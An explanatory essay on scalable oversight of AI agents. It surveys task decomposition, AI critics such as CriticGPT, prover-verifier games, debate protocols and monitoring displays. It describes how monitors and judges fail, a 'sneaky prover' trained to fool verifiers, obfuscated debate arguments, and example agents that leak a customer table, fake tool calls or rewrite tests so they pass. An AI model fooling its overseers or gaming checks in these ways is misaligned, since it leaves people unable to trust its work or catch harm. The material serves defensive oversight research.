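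For the final test, Wu and colleagues did pay people to read the books. Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5. But on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

Today's models are far better than GPT-3, so these scores are out of date. The more lasting finding is that whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from one level to the next. A rater who sees only the level below will approve a summary that faithfully repeats the mistakes in that level.

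### How small errors add up

Suppose the company splits the agent's 400 actions into 50 parts, and a reviewer judges each part correctly 98% of the time. If her mistakes are independent, the chance that all 50 judgements are right is:

0.98^50 = 0.36

She makes one mistake on average and has only a 36% chance of making none. For a 90% chance, she would need to be right about each part 99.8% of the time.

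How much harm this does depends on how the company uses the judgements. In a long calculation, a single missed error can make the result wrong because each step builds on the one before. If the reviewer is looking for one harmful part, she still has a 98% chance of recognising it, but a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the other 49. A colleague can then recheck the parts she flagged.

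Leike and colleagues left open whether errors grow from level to level or whether a well-designed process would dampen them. One of their suggestions was to use several agents instead of one. The same can be done with reviewers, by having two people judge each part and a third settle any disagreement:

| Who judges each part | Chance that a part is judged correctly | Chance that all 50 are |
|---|---|---|
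| One reviewer | 98% | 36% |
| Two, with a third to settle disagreements, independent mistakes | 99.9% | 94% |
| The same, but all three share half of their mistakes | 99.0% | 60% |

If reviewers make mistakes independently, adding more of them is well worth the extra work. They disagree on about two parts in 50, so the company needs about 102 judgements instead of 50. But if they share half their mistakes, even a hundred reviewers would get the whole set right only about 61% of the time.

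AI checkers also share fewer mistakes if they come from different model families. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that on a broad test of knowledge, a model of the same size from another family detected wrong answers as well as a much stronger model. On open-ended questions that required recalling facts, the stronger model was better.

### Faults that exist only in the whole

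Adding reviewers doesn't help when each part is harmless on its own. Suppose an agent copies a customer table at action 40, gives the copy a dull name at action 190 and uploads it at action 370. If three people each read one of these parts, all three could correctly judge their part to be fine and approve it.

Wu and colleagues encountered this problem when summarising novels. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks a character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means a dance. The model had only the passage, so it summarised the request as a marriage proposal. A summary can also miss growing love or resentment if each sign of it is too small to mention.

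A company can look for such faults by dividing the same record in more than one way. If it also groups the agent's actions by file, the copying, renaming and uploading appear together. Moving the cuts can also reveal a problem. Wu and colleagues found that the summary of a book changed significantly when they divided the book in different places, so a claim that appears in only one version deserves checking. A reviewer can trace it back through the lower-level summaries to the original text. The company can also compare the start of the run with the end, for example by listing who had access to the customer data before and after.

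Safety evidence has a similar problem. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that research results can each be correct and still lead to a wrong conclusion when combined, because they share assumptions or methods. Ten tests that find an agent honest may provide little more evidence than one if the agent could recognise all ten as tests. Bowkis and colleagues say existing decomposition methods have no good way to combine such evidence.

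Some tasks don't split naturally. Xu and colleagues warn that splitting a task can cause new failures when the smaller questions are too vague or lose their context. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers an alternative, in which each expert only rules out answers in their own field. A database specialist may not know why a payment system failed, but may be able to rule out the database as the cause.

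### Have an AI point to the fault

A critic is a model that points out specific faults in a piece of work. It relies on people's ability to recognise a fault once the critic has shown it to them.

For example, suppose a program should open only files inside a folder called /safedir, and it checks this by testing whether a file's path begins with "/safedir". Files in a folder called /safedir-old would also pass the test. A reviewer could easily miss this and approve the check because it looks sensible, but once she knows about the fault, she can confirm it in seconds.

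OpenAI's critic, CriticGPT, caught this fault in code that ChatGPT had written. To train it, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had found it in a review (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The programmers also had to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. They then rated critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had caught it.

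CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience in the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think people did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know the specialised software involved. They also say better human reviewers surely exist.

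In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the second reviewer found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers who had no critiques lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT both selected the answers to recheck and pointed reviewers to possible problems, so the difference doesn't show how much the critiques alone helped.

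A critic that reports more faults also invents more. To adjust this balance, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 possible critiques, scored each for quality, and added a bonus for every passage the critique commented on. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which caught more bugs but contained more false claims and trivial complaints. Changing the bonus is much like changing a monitor's criterion, and they didn't know which setting was best.

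People who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did alone. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, which suggests that reviewers are better at rejecting false claims than at finding what the critic missed. They may also reject true claims, because raters can trust an assistant too little as well as too much, as Bridgers (2024), of Google DeepMind, warns in her talk *Scalable Oversight*.

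OpenAI tested CriticGPT on short code and didn't study bugs spread over many lines. CriticGPT may therefore not help much with the agent that copies, renames and uploads a table.

### Newer critics and what they miss

More recent tests have critics review scientific papers, which are longer and harder to judge. *PRISM* (2026) found that one AI system reported 64.4% of the critical flaws in a set of papers, compared with 31.1% for human reviewers. The human reviewers may have noticed flaws they didn't write down. About 3.6% of the flaws this system reported were invented, compared with 16.2% for another system. None of the invented flaws were critical.

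AI reviewers can invent faults that sound convincing. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) describes some that confidently criticised the figures in papers when they had received only the text. A person checking an AI's review should therefore ask for the evidence behind each comment. CriticGPT attaches its comments to quotations from the work, which at least shows her where to look.

Several critics together find more errors than one critic does. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested a range of AI systems on them. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which also increase when a company combines critics.

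All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. People are also bad at noticing what is missing, so a human reviewer may not catch such errors. A checklist of what the work must contain, such as an approval before each payment, lets a person or a program check for each item.

People and AI critics seem to notice different things. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers mostly commented on different paragraphs. A company that replaces its human reviews with AI critiques could therefore miss some of the faults that people find on their own.

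### Check the critic's work

If a critique is too hard to judge, another critic can check it. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how the organisers of AAAI-26, an AI conference, used a second model to look for problems in AI-written reviews of submitted papers.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes judgement easier for people. Their 32 participants answered multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. At the first level of the experiment, they worked alone. At the second, they read two other people's answers and reasoning, then wrote a critique before choosing an answer. At the third, they also read two critiques.

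Accuracy rose with each level, but people at the higher levels benefited from more of other people's work. Wen and colleagues therefore also took majority votes among people who had written critiques, using about the same total effort:

| Exam questions | Alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among critiques, equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
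| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

The extra level beat the vote by 0 to 4 percentage points, or fewer than three questions on each 64-question exam. Much of the benefit seems to come from having more people work on each question.

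Participants then judged AI models' answers and critiques on questions where the models outperformed them. On mathematics, people alone were right 43.8% of the time and the larger of two models was right 63.3% of the time. People who read two of this model's answers reached 68.8%, and those who also read two of its critiques reached 70.3%. Adding a third level lowered their accuracy to 65.6%, and accuracy also fell in two of the other three combinations of model and exam. A company that tries this should probably stop at a critique of the critiques.

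The models were bad at checking themselves. Qwen2.5 14B, for example, found the right answer only 1.1% of the time when it received two wrong answers to critique. Newer models may do better, but a chain of critics is still weak if every critic starts from the same mistake.

### Train the system to show its working

An agent can also learn to write work that is easier to check. This relies on people's ability to follow short steps when each clearly leads to the next.

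Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model this way on primary-school mathematics. Its answers improved, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

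Kirchner and colleagues then trained a prover, which writes solutions, against a much smaller verifier, which scores how likely each solution is to be correct. They wanted the pair to have two properties:

- Completeness: the prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover that is trying to fool it.

For a monitor, a failure of soundness is a missed fault, and rejecting a correct solution is a false alarm. Training alternated between two steps:

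1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. The prover writes solutions under instructions to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that do.

The verifier then also trains on the new solutions, so the sneaky prover has to make subtler errors and the helpful prover has to write more clearly. Over several rounds, the helpful prover got more answers right, and people checked its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the model before training. People got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

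Training worked when the verifier's original training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth as much, training became unstable, and with an equal amount, the solutions were hard for people to read. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that other training settings would have fixed these problems.

Training a model to write readable solutions lowered its accuracy, a loss known as the legibility tax. The helpful prover got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) divides the work between two models to try to avoid this loss. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites the solution to be easier to check while keeping the same answer. The solver was right on 57.0% of the test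 problems and the translator on 56.9%. The paper's version of the older method reached only 22.3%.

Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people, so it isn't clear whether reviewers would find them easier to check. But their approach could suit a company that rents its agent and can't retrain it, because it doesn't change the solver.

Both studies used mathematics problems with known answers, but a company rarely has known answers for its agents' work. People also make mistakes that a formal verifier isn't supposed to make. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for this by modelling a person who may accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, with a separate limit on each kind of error. Unlike the calculation with 50 parts, it doesn't assume that the rounds of questioning are independent.

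A clear solution can help a reviewer check whether a program works, but it doesn't necessarily show her why the agent wrote it that way.

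## Have two systems argue before a human judge

An AI system that gains by exposing an agent's mistakes could challenge the agent's account of its work. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human judge decides which won. A critic also points out faults, but a debater has to defend its criticism against an opponent that knows the work equally well, so the judge has help deciding whether the criticism is fair.

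### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. The game has five steps:

1. Two systems, Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, for instance whoever made the most useful true statement.
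5. The winner gains what the loser loses.

Debate relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie. A lying system has to keep every later statement consistent with the false one, while its opponent needs to find only one contradiction that the judge can recognise. If lying is harder, each system does best by telling the truth, because the other would expose a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this assumption as something to test for each kind of question.

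After successful training, the systems should give honest answers at step 2, making the rest of the debate unnecessary. A company that monitors someone else's agent can't rely on such training, so it would have to run the whole debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI system has written a large code change and a second system claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The second disputes a single step, a call to a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company's servers run a different version from the one documented. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the code change.

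A debate stays short because it follows only one line of argument, and a debater who abandons that line loses. If both sides choose their best replies, that single line is evidence about all the arguments they could have made.

Debate can also expose faults that appear only when several actions are considered together, because a debater can point out in one statement that a system copied, renamed and uploaded a customer table.

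### What the complexity result says

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they need, to show how much a judge might gain from debate. They replace the judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, q.

| What the judge does | Formula | Problems within reach |
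|---|---|---|
| Answers the question alone | H(q) | P |
| Checks an answer, x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Checks an answer after one reply, y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Judges after many alternating statements | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". In the third row, Alice wins if there is an answer that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. Researchers believe, but haven't proved, that PSPACE is far larger than P or NP.

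Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million. She also has to say how many of them are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They repeat this process on that half, and after about 20 halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime and that Alice's counts add up.

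The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. The theorist can also choose a judge program to suit the problem, whereas a company has to work with the people it can hire. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment with an image classifier as the judge. The classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake any. Debate needs some evidence that the debaters can't fake. For example, a debate about whether a coin landed heads isn't useful if the judge never sees the coin.

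### When nobody can find the flaw

A debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to find the mistake. Researchers call such an argument an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that these arguments emerged naturally when humans debated in trials that Beth Barnes reported in 2020.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number has factors, but no known method can find them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but has to guess which. If they keep dividing the range he picks into ten, for six rounds in total, his guesses will all pick the range containing a particular factor in about one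 in a million debates.

The judge has no good rule for such a case. If she rules against Bob because he can't name the flaw, Alice wins with a false claim. If she accepts Bob's word that there is a flaw, he can defeat any long argument, including a correct one. She could face the same problem in a debate over an agent's 400 actions if both debaters suspect a fault but neither can find it.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids this by making the debaters write out the full argument in a form people can check. The side with the correct answer can then expect the higher payoff even with limited computing time. But Alice would have to document every part of the payment system in advance, which loses much of the benefit of narrowing the dispute.

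Cross-examination prevents a related trick, in which a debater changes what an earlier statement meant. Suppose Alice says that the agent sent no customer data outside the company. If Bob finds an upload of account numbers, she can say she meant only names and addresses, or the reverse if he finds names. With AI debaters, Bob can question a copy of Alice saved just after she made the statement. The copy doesn't know what he has found, so it can't adjust its answer. This is only a partial remedy, because if Alice doesn't know where the flaw in her argument is, her copy doesn't either.

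### Let the doubter give probabilities

In prover–estimator debate, the remedy that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
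4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until a person can judge it directly.

In the last round, Alice's payoff is:

payoff = direction × (verdict − Bob's probability)

The direction is +1 if Alice said the probability was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she accepted it. The verdict is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 if false. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

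Suppose Alice makes ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one at random and says 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten she gains 0.1, and otherwise she loses 0.9:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Therefore, if neither Alice nor Bob can find the flaw in an argument, Alice gains nothing on average. But if all ten claims are true and she knows it, she gains 0.1 every time. In earlier rounds, the protocol compares Bob's estimate for a claim with the value implied by his estimates for its parts, so Alice can also gain if his estimates are inconsistent.

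Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can match a dishonest Alice on average, but their upper bound on his computation can be far larger than hers. The bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only if Alice splits each claim into very few parts.

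For an honest Alice to win, her argument must also be stable, so that small doubts about its parts create only limited doubt about the conclusion. If the answer to each smaller claim changes with probability at most ε, then:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A lower ρ means a more stable argument. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with 50 steps, all of them necessary, has a ρ of 50. If one randomly chosen step contains an error, each step has only a 2% chance of being wrong, but the proof always fails.

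This difference matters because the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim. With three splits, an argument like the drug example needs about 64 debates, and one like the proof needs about 125,000.

Unfortunately, many claims in monitoring resemble the proof. The claim that none of an agent's 400 actions leaked data is false if even one did. Splitting the record in half each time lowers ρ to 2, but reaching single actions takes nine splits. Since 2⁹ is 512, the method offers no clear saving over checking all 400 actions. It suits conclusions that rest on much overlapping evidence, such as whether a new program handles most kinds of payment correctly.

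If Alice can support a claim only with an unstable argument, the protocol rejects the claim even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, and suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims that depend on every step. They also acknowledge that the main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability, and say that three of them have corrected it. The results concern average payoffs in training, so they don't guarantee a correct verdict in any particular debate.

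### When the judge hasn't read the story

Experiments with human judges have mostly used simpler debates in which the judge reads everything and picks an answer. They usually compare debate with consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one of two answers and the judge can ask questions. The adviser is assigned the wrong answer about half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave judges questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. The debaters had read the stories and could include short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants, mostly student debaters, took turns as judges and debaters. A judge could end a session at any time and received a small penalty for each extra round.

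Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and in 74% of 96 consultancies with a human adviser. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Dishonest human advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get an important piece of evidence from the adviser. A debate opponent has a reason to volunteer such evidence.

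When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, the advantage disappeared, and judges' accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and responded poorly to its opponent. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues added the consultancy and AI conditions partway through the study, and the participants changed over time, so the comparisons aren't perfectly controlled.

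*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a better result from AI debaters on the same kind of question. The software generated 16 versions of each argument and used the one a model rated most persuasive. After training and a selection test, 21 people served as judges. They were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

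Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy. Wrong verdicts most often occurred because the debater with the right answer argued poorly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Michael and colleagues also found that honest debaters had missed useful evidence in 46% of wrong verdicts. In a third of them, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing her mind. A company could prevent this by requiring another round in both situations.

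Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of more persuasive arguments, using AI models as judges. As persuasiveness increased, the judges became less accurate in consultancies but more accurate in debates, because persuasive debaters improved more when they had the right answer. The advantage of truth therefore seems to depend on having an opponent. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found a similar result in one-sided conversations with AI, where true and false arguments were equally persuasive to people who weren't confident beforehand. Reviewers are most likely to ask for advice when they aren't confident.

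### When nothing is hidden from the judge

The story experiments create an expert by hiding the text from the judge. An AI system may instead have an advantage in reasoning or general knowledge, which it can't prove with a quotation. The evidence for debate is weaker in that situation.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which judges already had opinions. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views and half were sceptical. GPT-4o argued the cases using reference sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

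Much of the harm in consultancy came from advisers who talked judges out of correct answers. Judges who started out right but heard an adviser argue for the wrong answer kept their answer only 49.3% of the time. Final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy among mainstream judges. Among sceptical judges the gap was 4.7 points, which could have been due to chance.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave the debaters no special sources. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technical developments, with three statements of up to 100 words each. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

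The rise after debate is statistically significant, but the judges in that group started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is small enough that guessing could also produce the final score of 57.6%. The nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be due to chance.

| Experiment | Judge's disadvantage | Accuracy without help | After consultancy | After debate |
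|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Hadn't read the story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Hadn't read the story | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Hadn't read the story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debaters had reference sources | 61% to 63% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Lacked specialist knowledge | 41.3% (debate group), 51.3% (consultancy group) | 48.8% | 57.6% |

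Carro and colleagues review earlier work with similar results. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when the debaters had no extra information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In 2022, short debates about stories didn't help judges even though the debaters had information the judges lacked. The one-turn debates in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues didn't help raters either.

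*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging about judges who see both the problem and the proposed answer, although it mainly studies debate as a way to set training rewards. It also cites a finding by Engels and colleagues that debate succeeds less often as the overseen system becomes stronger.

### What a company could use it for

A reviewer with a 400-action log is in some ways like a judge who hasn't read the story. She doesn't have time to read the whole log, but two debaters could show her the important lines. Software can check each quotation against the log, which has to be one the agent can't alter, since agents sometimes fake tool calls. If she wouldn't understand the lines even after reading them, she is more like the judges in the study by Carro and colleagues.

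Debate also takes time. Sessions in the study by Rahman and colleagues lasted about 11 minutes, so debating all of the company's 1,009 daily flags would take about 185 hours instead of 50. Debate makes more sense for the few dozen flags that remain after a second monitor removes most of the false alarms.

In the experiments, one answer was right and the other wrong, so judges had no reason to favour either side in advance. By contrast, only 9 of the 1,009 flagged cases are harmful. A judge who was right 88% of the time on both harmful and harmless cases would uphold about 8 of the 9 true accusations and 120 of the 1,000 false ones, so only one in 16 of the accusations she upheld would be true.

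Forcing an AI system to accuse the agent in every case also produces a thousand well-argued false accusations a day. The original rules let both sides give the same answer, so the company could let the accuser concede. It would then have to check that the accuser isn't conceding cases of real harm.

Several judges may be better than one for the hardest cases. Carro and colleagues found that majority votes were right 62.5% of the time after people read a debate, up from 43.1% before. In a separate test, discussion among the judges after the debate didn't help, so the company could skip it and just count their votes.

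### When judges share the same mistake

Votes only help if most judges would get the question right. To analyse what happens when they wouldn't, theorists treat the judge as an oracle, H, which answers any question put to it:

H: X → ΔY

X is the set of possible questions, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over the possible answers. For each question, H describes how often judges would give each answer. Suppose 70% of reviewers would say that a certain upload was permitted. A majority of 15 independent reviewers would then say so 95% of the time, whether or not it was permitted. Adding reviewers reduces random noise, but when most reviewers would be wrong, it also makes a wrong verdict more likely.

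If the company knows which questions its reviewers get wrong, it can send those to a specialist. The problem is harder if it knows that they are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, but not which ones. A debate protocol then has to reach safe conclusions even if some of the judge's answers are wrong.

One proposed remedy lets Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, overrule the judge. He chooses a rule for rejecting some of the judge's answers and may replace those answers with anything he likes, as long as the rule covers no more than a fraction ε of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only when her argument would still hold if the judge were wrong on any set of questions that small. If the judge is wrong no more often than that, Alice can't win by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

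The rule would be far too long to write down, so the protocol uses a form of cross-examination. A copy of Bob is saved at the start of the debate and asked whether to reject each answer. The copy is reset every time so that it can't adapt. It is also tested on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many.

The remedy may block too many true arguments. Suppose Alice shows that the upload was permitted by citing the user's instruction, the company's policy and a signed approval. Three questions are a negligible share of all the questions a judge could face, so Bob can reject all three answers and stay within his limit. A random sample would almost never reveal these rejections. The protocol saves the copy after Bob has seen the case, so he can choose his rejections to fit it. If he had to choose his rule before seeing the case, he would need to predict all the judge's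 mistakes.

The measured error rate of reviewers also depends on which questions the company counts. Reviewers might be wrong on 1% of the questions they ordinarily see, but debaters trained to win could steer nearly every debate toward that 1%. The company can record which questions its debates end on, but it needs the correct answers to know how often reviewers get those questions wrong.

For some questions, the company can get better answers by giving a team of experts more time. It can also raise ε until the protocol stops producing useful results, then lower it slightly. This sets ε by how much caution the company can apply and still get useful results, which may be less than the reviewers' mistakes require. Nobody has yet shown that the remedy works for debaters with limited computing power.

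Even without the full protocol, a company can have experts recheck a random sample of the questions that decided its debates. The error rate on ordinary reviews could be much lower than the rate on these questions.

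## Lay out the display so that faults stand out

Whether a case comes from a monitor, a critic or a debate, someone eventually has to judge it from what is on a screen. A good display can't supply evidence that the company never recorded, but it can save the reviewer from searching for evidence that the company already has. A designer can work in this order:

1. List the limits the overseen system must respect.
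2. For each limit, choose a measurement that changes when the system breaks it.
3. Show the most important measurements in the form people read most accurately.
4. Show the expected value beside the actual one.
5. Reserve one striking feature, such as a colour, for one class of event.
6. Let the reviewer go from the overview to the raw evidence in one step.

The first two steps come from process control, where operators watch power stations and chemical plants through instruments. The others draw mainly on perception research and a few recent studies of agent interfaces. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on AI agents.

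### Start from the limits

Control-room designers used to list the faults that might occur and give operators the information to diagnose each one. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, objected that these lists leave out the events behind the worst accidents, because no designer foresaw them.

The alternative, ecological interface design, starts with how the system behaves when it is working. A working plant stays within constraints set by physics, its construction and its purpose, and a fault breaks at least one of them. If the display shows every constraint relevant to the plant's goals, operators have a chance of noticing a fault that nobody predicted.

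Suppose a tank takes in 10 litres of water a second and lets out 8:

change in stored water = inflow − outflow = 2 litres a second

If the tank should be gaining 2 litres a second but is gaining only 1, a litre a second is escaping somewhere. Each reading can look normal by itself, so the operator needs to compare all three. The comparison reveals the loss whether a pipe has cracked or somebody has opened a valve the designer forgot about.

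A company can monitor its AI agents the same way. It can't list every way an agent might leak customer data, but it can set the limit that no customer data leaves the company and monitor outgoing data for violations.

Vicente and Rasmussen give three principles, one for each way that people control a complex system:

- For practised movements, let operators act directly on what they see, and build large shapes on the screen out of smaller ones.
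- For familiar situations, give each constraint its own cue, so that a cue always has the same meaning.
- For new problems, show the system at several levels, from its purpose down to its parts.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows why the second principle is needed. Operators judged the amount of cooling water from the level in one vessel, the pressurizer. This usually worked, but it failed once the coolant reached its boiling point and steam formed. The operators concluded that the pressurizer held plenty of water when it was mostly full of steam. A display that showed directly that the coolant had reached its boiling point would have warned them that the level was no longer reliable.

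When an agent writes code, "All tests passed" is a similar cue. It usually means the code works, but not if the agent has rewritten the tests. So a display that shows the number of tests passed should also show any changes to the tests.

For the third principle, Vicente and Rasmussen describe a system at five levels, which they call an abstraction hierarchy. Moving up shows why something is there, and moving down shows how it works. The last column is one possible version for an agent rewriting a payment system.

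| Level | What it describes | In the agent's run |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system is for | Customers pay the right amount, and their data stays private |
| Flows | Movement of mass, energy, information or value | Customer data read and sent, money moved |
| Functions | The basic jobs that serve the purpose | Testing, releasing code, controlling access |
| Components | The parts and their connections | Files, databases, accounts, servers |
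| Physical form | Appearance and location | File paths and lines in the log |

Most agent logs show only the bottom two levels. A reviewer can see that the agent wrote a file to a certain path, but she has to work out for herself whether customer data moved.

Vicente and Rasmussen tested the third principle on a simulated plant with two water reservoirs. One display showed only the component settings and the plant's target values. The other also showed the higher levels. Experts and novices watched the plant for 25 to 30 seconds, then recalled its final state and said what, if anything, was wrong.

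The fuller display led to better diagnoses, mainly among the experts. People who diagnosed well also tended to remember the higher-level values, but memory for component settings had no significant link to diagnosis. The benefit seems to depend on knowing how the plant works, so a similar display probably won't help much if a company's reviewer doesn't understand payment systems.

The experiment provides limited evidence about perception, because the better display contained more information and Vicente and Rasmussen deliberately kept people from relying on practised visual cues. The result supports showing the higher levels, but doesn't establish what shape or colour to give them.

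### Let a broken relation change the shape

Some displays have an emergent feature, a property of the whole picture that none of its parts has alone. For the tank, a designer could draw one bar for the expected gain in water and another for the measured gain, and join their tops with a line. The line is level when the two agree and slopes when water is escaping, so the operator doesn't have to subtract.

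Vicente and Rasmussen cite an old experiment by Brunswik that suggests why this might help. People judged the size of an object either by eye or by arithmetic. Those who calculated hit the exact answer more often, but their answers were more than ten times as spread out, because some were wildly wrong. An operator can see from a sloping line that something is off, then read by how much from the figures printed beside it.

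They also cite two studies in which people performed better when the display's emergent features matched the system's constraints.

*Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes a display by Michels and colleagues that uses the same idea. It combines data from the patient monitor, the ventilator and the drug pumps, and arranges them from left to right in the order that gases and drugs pass through the body, starting with breathing. When a value goes out of range, its graphical element moves past a threshold, so the display has a different shape for a patient in trouble than for a healthy one.

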